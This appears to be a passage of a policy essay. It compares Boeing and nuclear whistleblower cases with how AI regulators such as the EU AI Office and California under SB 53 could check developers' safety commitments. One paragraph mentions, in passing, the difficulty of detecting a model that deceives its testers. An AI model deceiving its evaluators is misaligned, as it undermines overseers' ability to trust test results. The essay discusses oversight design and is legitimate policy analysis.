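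| John Barnett, quality manager at the 787 factory, 2017 | Boeing had lost defective parts, left metal slivers near wiring and had faulty emergency oxygen equipment | The FAA confirmed that at least 53 parts were missing and found slivers in aircraft Boeing had certified as clean; it did not substantiate the oxygen claim |
| Anonymous commenter on an aviation website, January 2024 | A 737 MAX left the factory without the bolts that held a panel in place | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) confirmed it |
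| Sam Salehpour, quality engineer, 2024 | Workers forced 787 fuselage sections together and left gaps that could shorten the aircraft's life | Boeing disputed the danger and cited fatigue tests; the FAA investigated but does not appear to have published a finding |
| Unnamed 787 worker, 2024 | Colleagues had recorded a required test that they never did | Boeing confirmed misconduct and told the FAA, which opened an investigation |

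Pierson emailed the head of the 737 programme four months before the first crash and urged him to stop production. He was right to worry about the aircraft, but the crashes alone don't show that his diagnosis was correct. His email was about the factory, and the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down was a design problem. Ethiopian investigators later blamed the bad sensor reading in the second crash on an electrical fault that arose in production, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

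The FAA could not substantiate Barnett's claim about the oxygen equipment because Boeing said it was already working on the problem. That does not establish that the equipment worked. The Department of Labor rejected his separate retaliation complaint, but that decision did not change the fact that parts were missing. He was still pursuing the retaliation case when he died in March 2024.

The 787 worker's report is the closest match to a report that an AI developer skipped a safety test. Boeing found that several people had recorded tests they had not done, and said this posed no immediate danger to aircraft in service. Investigators could establish that the records were false without deciding how safe a 787 should be.

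Official reviews were much harder on the FAA, which lets some Boeing employees carry out inspections and approvals on its behalf. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator session, with results he considered catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

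Problems remained after Congress tightened the rules. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's employees were confused about how to report concerns and doubted that the company would protect them. That October the Department of Transportation's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production ineffective. In its 2025 final report on the missing bolts, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

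In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague, acting for the agency, had judged non-compliant. The FAA could treat this pressure as a possible violation because its rules protect the independence of people who sign approvals on its behalf. AI safety staff have described similar pressure from launch dates, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such legal protection.

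### What AI oversight bodies have in late 2026

Five features help these regulators turn an allegation into a finding. Investigators have rules to compare the event with and the access they need to see what happened. Deadlines keep complaints from being neglected. Replies let workers correct mistakes, and published figures show whether the regulator is doing its job. The table compares the NRC with the two bodies best placed to act on an AI insider's report, as of early December 2026.

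| Feature | NRC | EU AI Office | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standard | Licences and detailed regulations | The AI Act's duties; its code of practice is voluntary | The developer's own published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow |
| Access | Inspectors based at reactors | Can demand documents and evaluate models since August 2026, but has no inspectors inside companies | Can investigate and sue, but has no AI inspectors |
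| Deadlines | Board within about 30 days; regular reviews after six months | No comparable public timetable | None for answering a worker |
| Reply to the worker | Acknowledgement, updates and a reasoned closing letter | Its reporting tool allows anonymous two-way contact | SB 53 requires updates from the company, not the state |
| Published figures | Monthly counts and annual reports | No comparable statistics yet | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

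The AI Office is closest to having the powers it needs, but it has only just begun to use them. California can enforce a promise that the NRC's staff would consider specific, but it has no one on site to see whether the developer keeps it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have technical staff and test models by agreement, but neither can force a developer to open its records in response to an employee's complaint. The audits in September's White House accord are also voluntary.

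New powers alone would not be enough for an AI regulator. Inspectors at the Millstone nuclear plant and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, already had access and rules to enforce, and in each case someone inside the system knew about the problem. An AI regulator would also need staff with the time and independence to compare a worker's report with the developer's safety commitment, and managers who would let them act on what they found.

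### Whether AI is too unsettled for this

AI developers can object that engineers have spent decades refining the standards that nuclear and aviation regulators apply, including tests for parts such as valves and bolts. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, so a regulator asked to decide whether an evaluation was good enough might impose one expert's opinion or lock in a test that becomes useless a year later.

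This is a strong objection to asking a regulator to rule that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to asking whether a developer did what it promised. If a framework requires an evaluation before release, an inspector can compare the dates of the evaluation and the release. The inspector can also check whether the Safety Advisory Group received the results, or whether monitoring was switched on during a particular run. These checks don't require a theory of deception. The false 787 test records and Millstone's early fuel transfers were violations of this kind.

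Vague promises are harder to check than specific ones. An inspector could have confirmed that GPT-4o was tested for a single week, but would still have had to judge whether that was enough. Enforcing only specific promises could also encourage developers to make fewer. A nuclear plant often needs the NRC's approval to change the terms of its licence, whereas SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A regulator could reduce the risk of developers dropping specific promises by requiring every framework to include a few dated, checkable steps, while leaving developers free to improve the tests.
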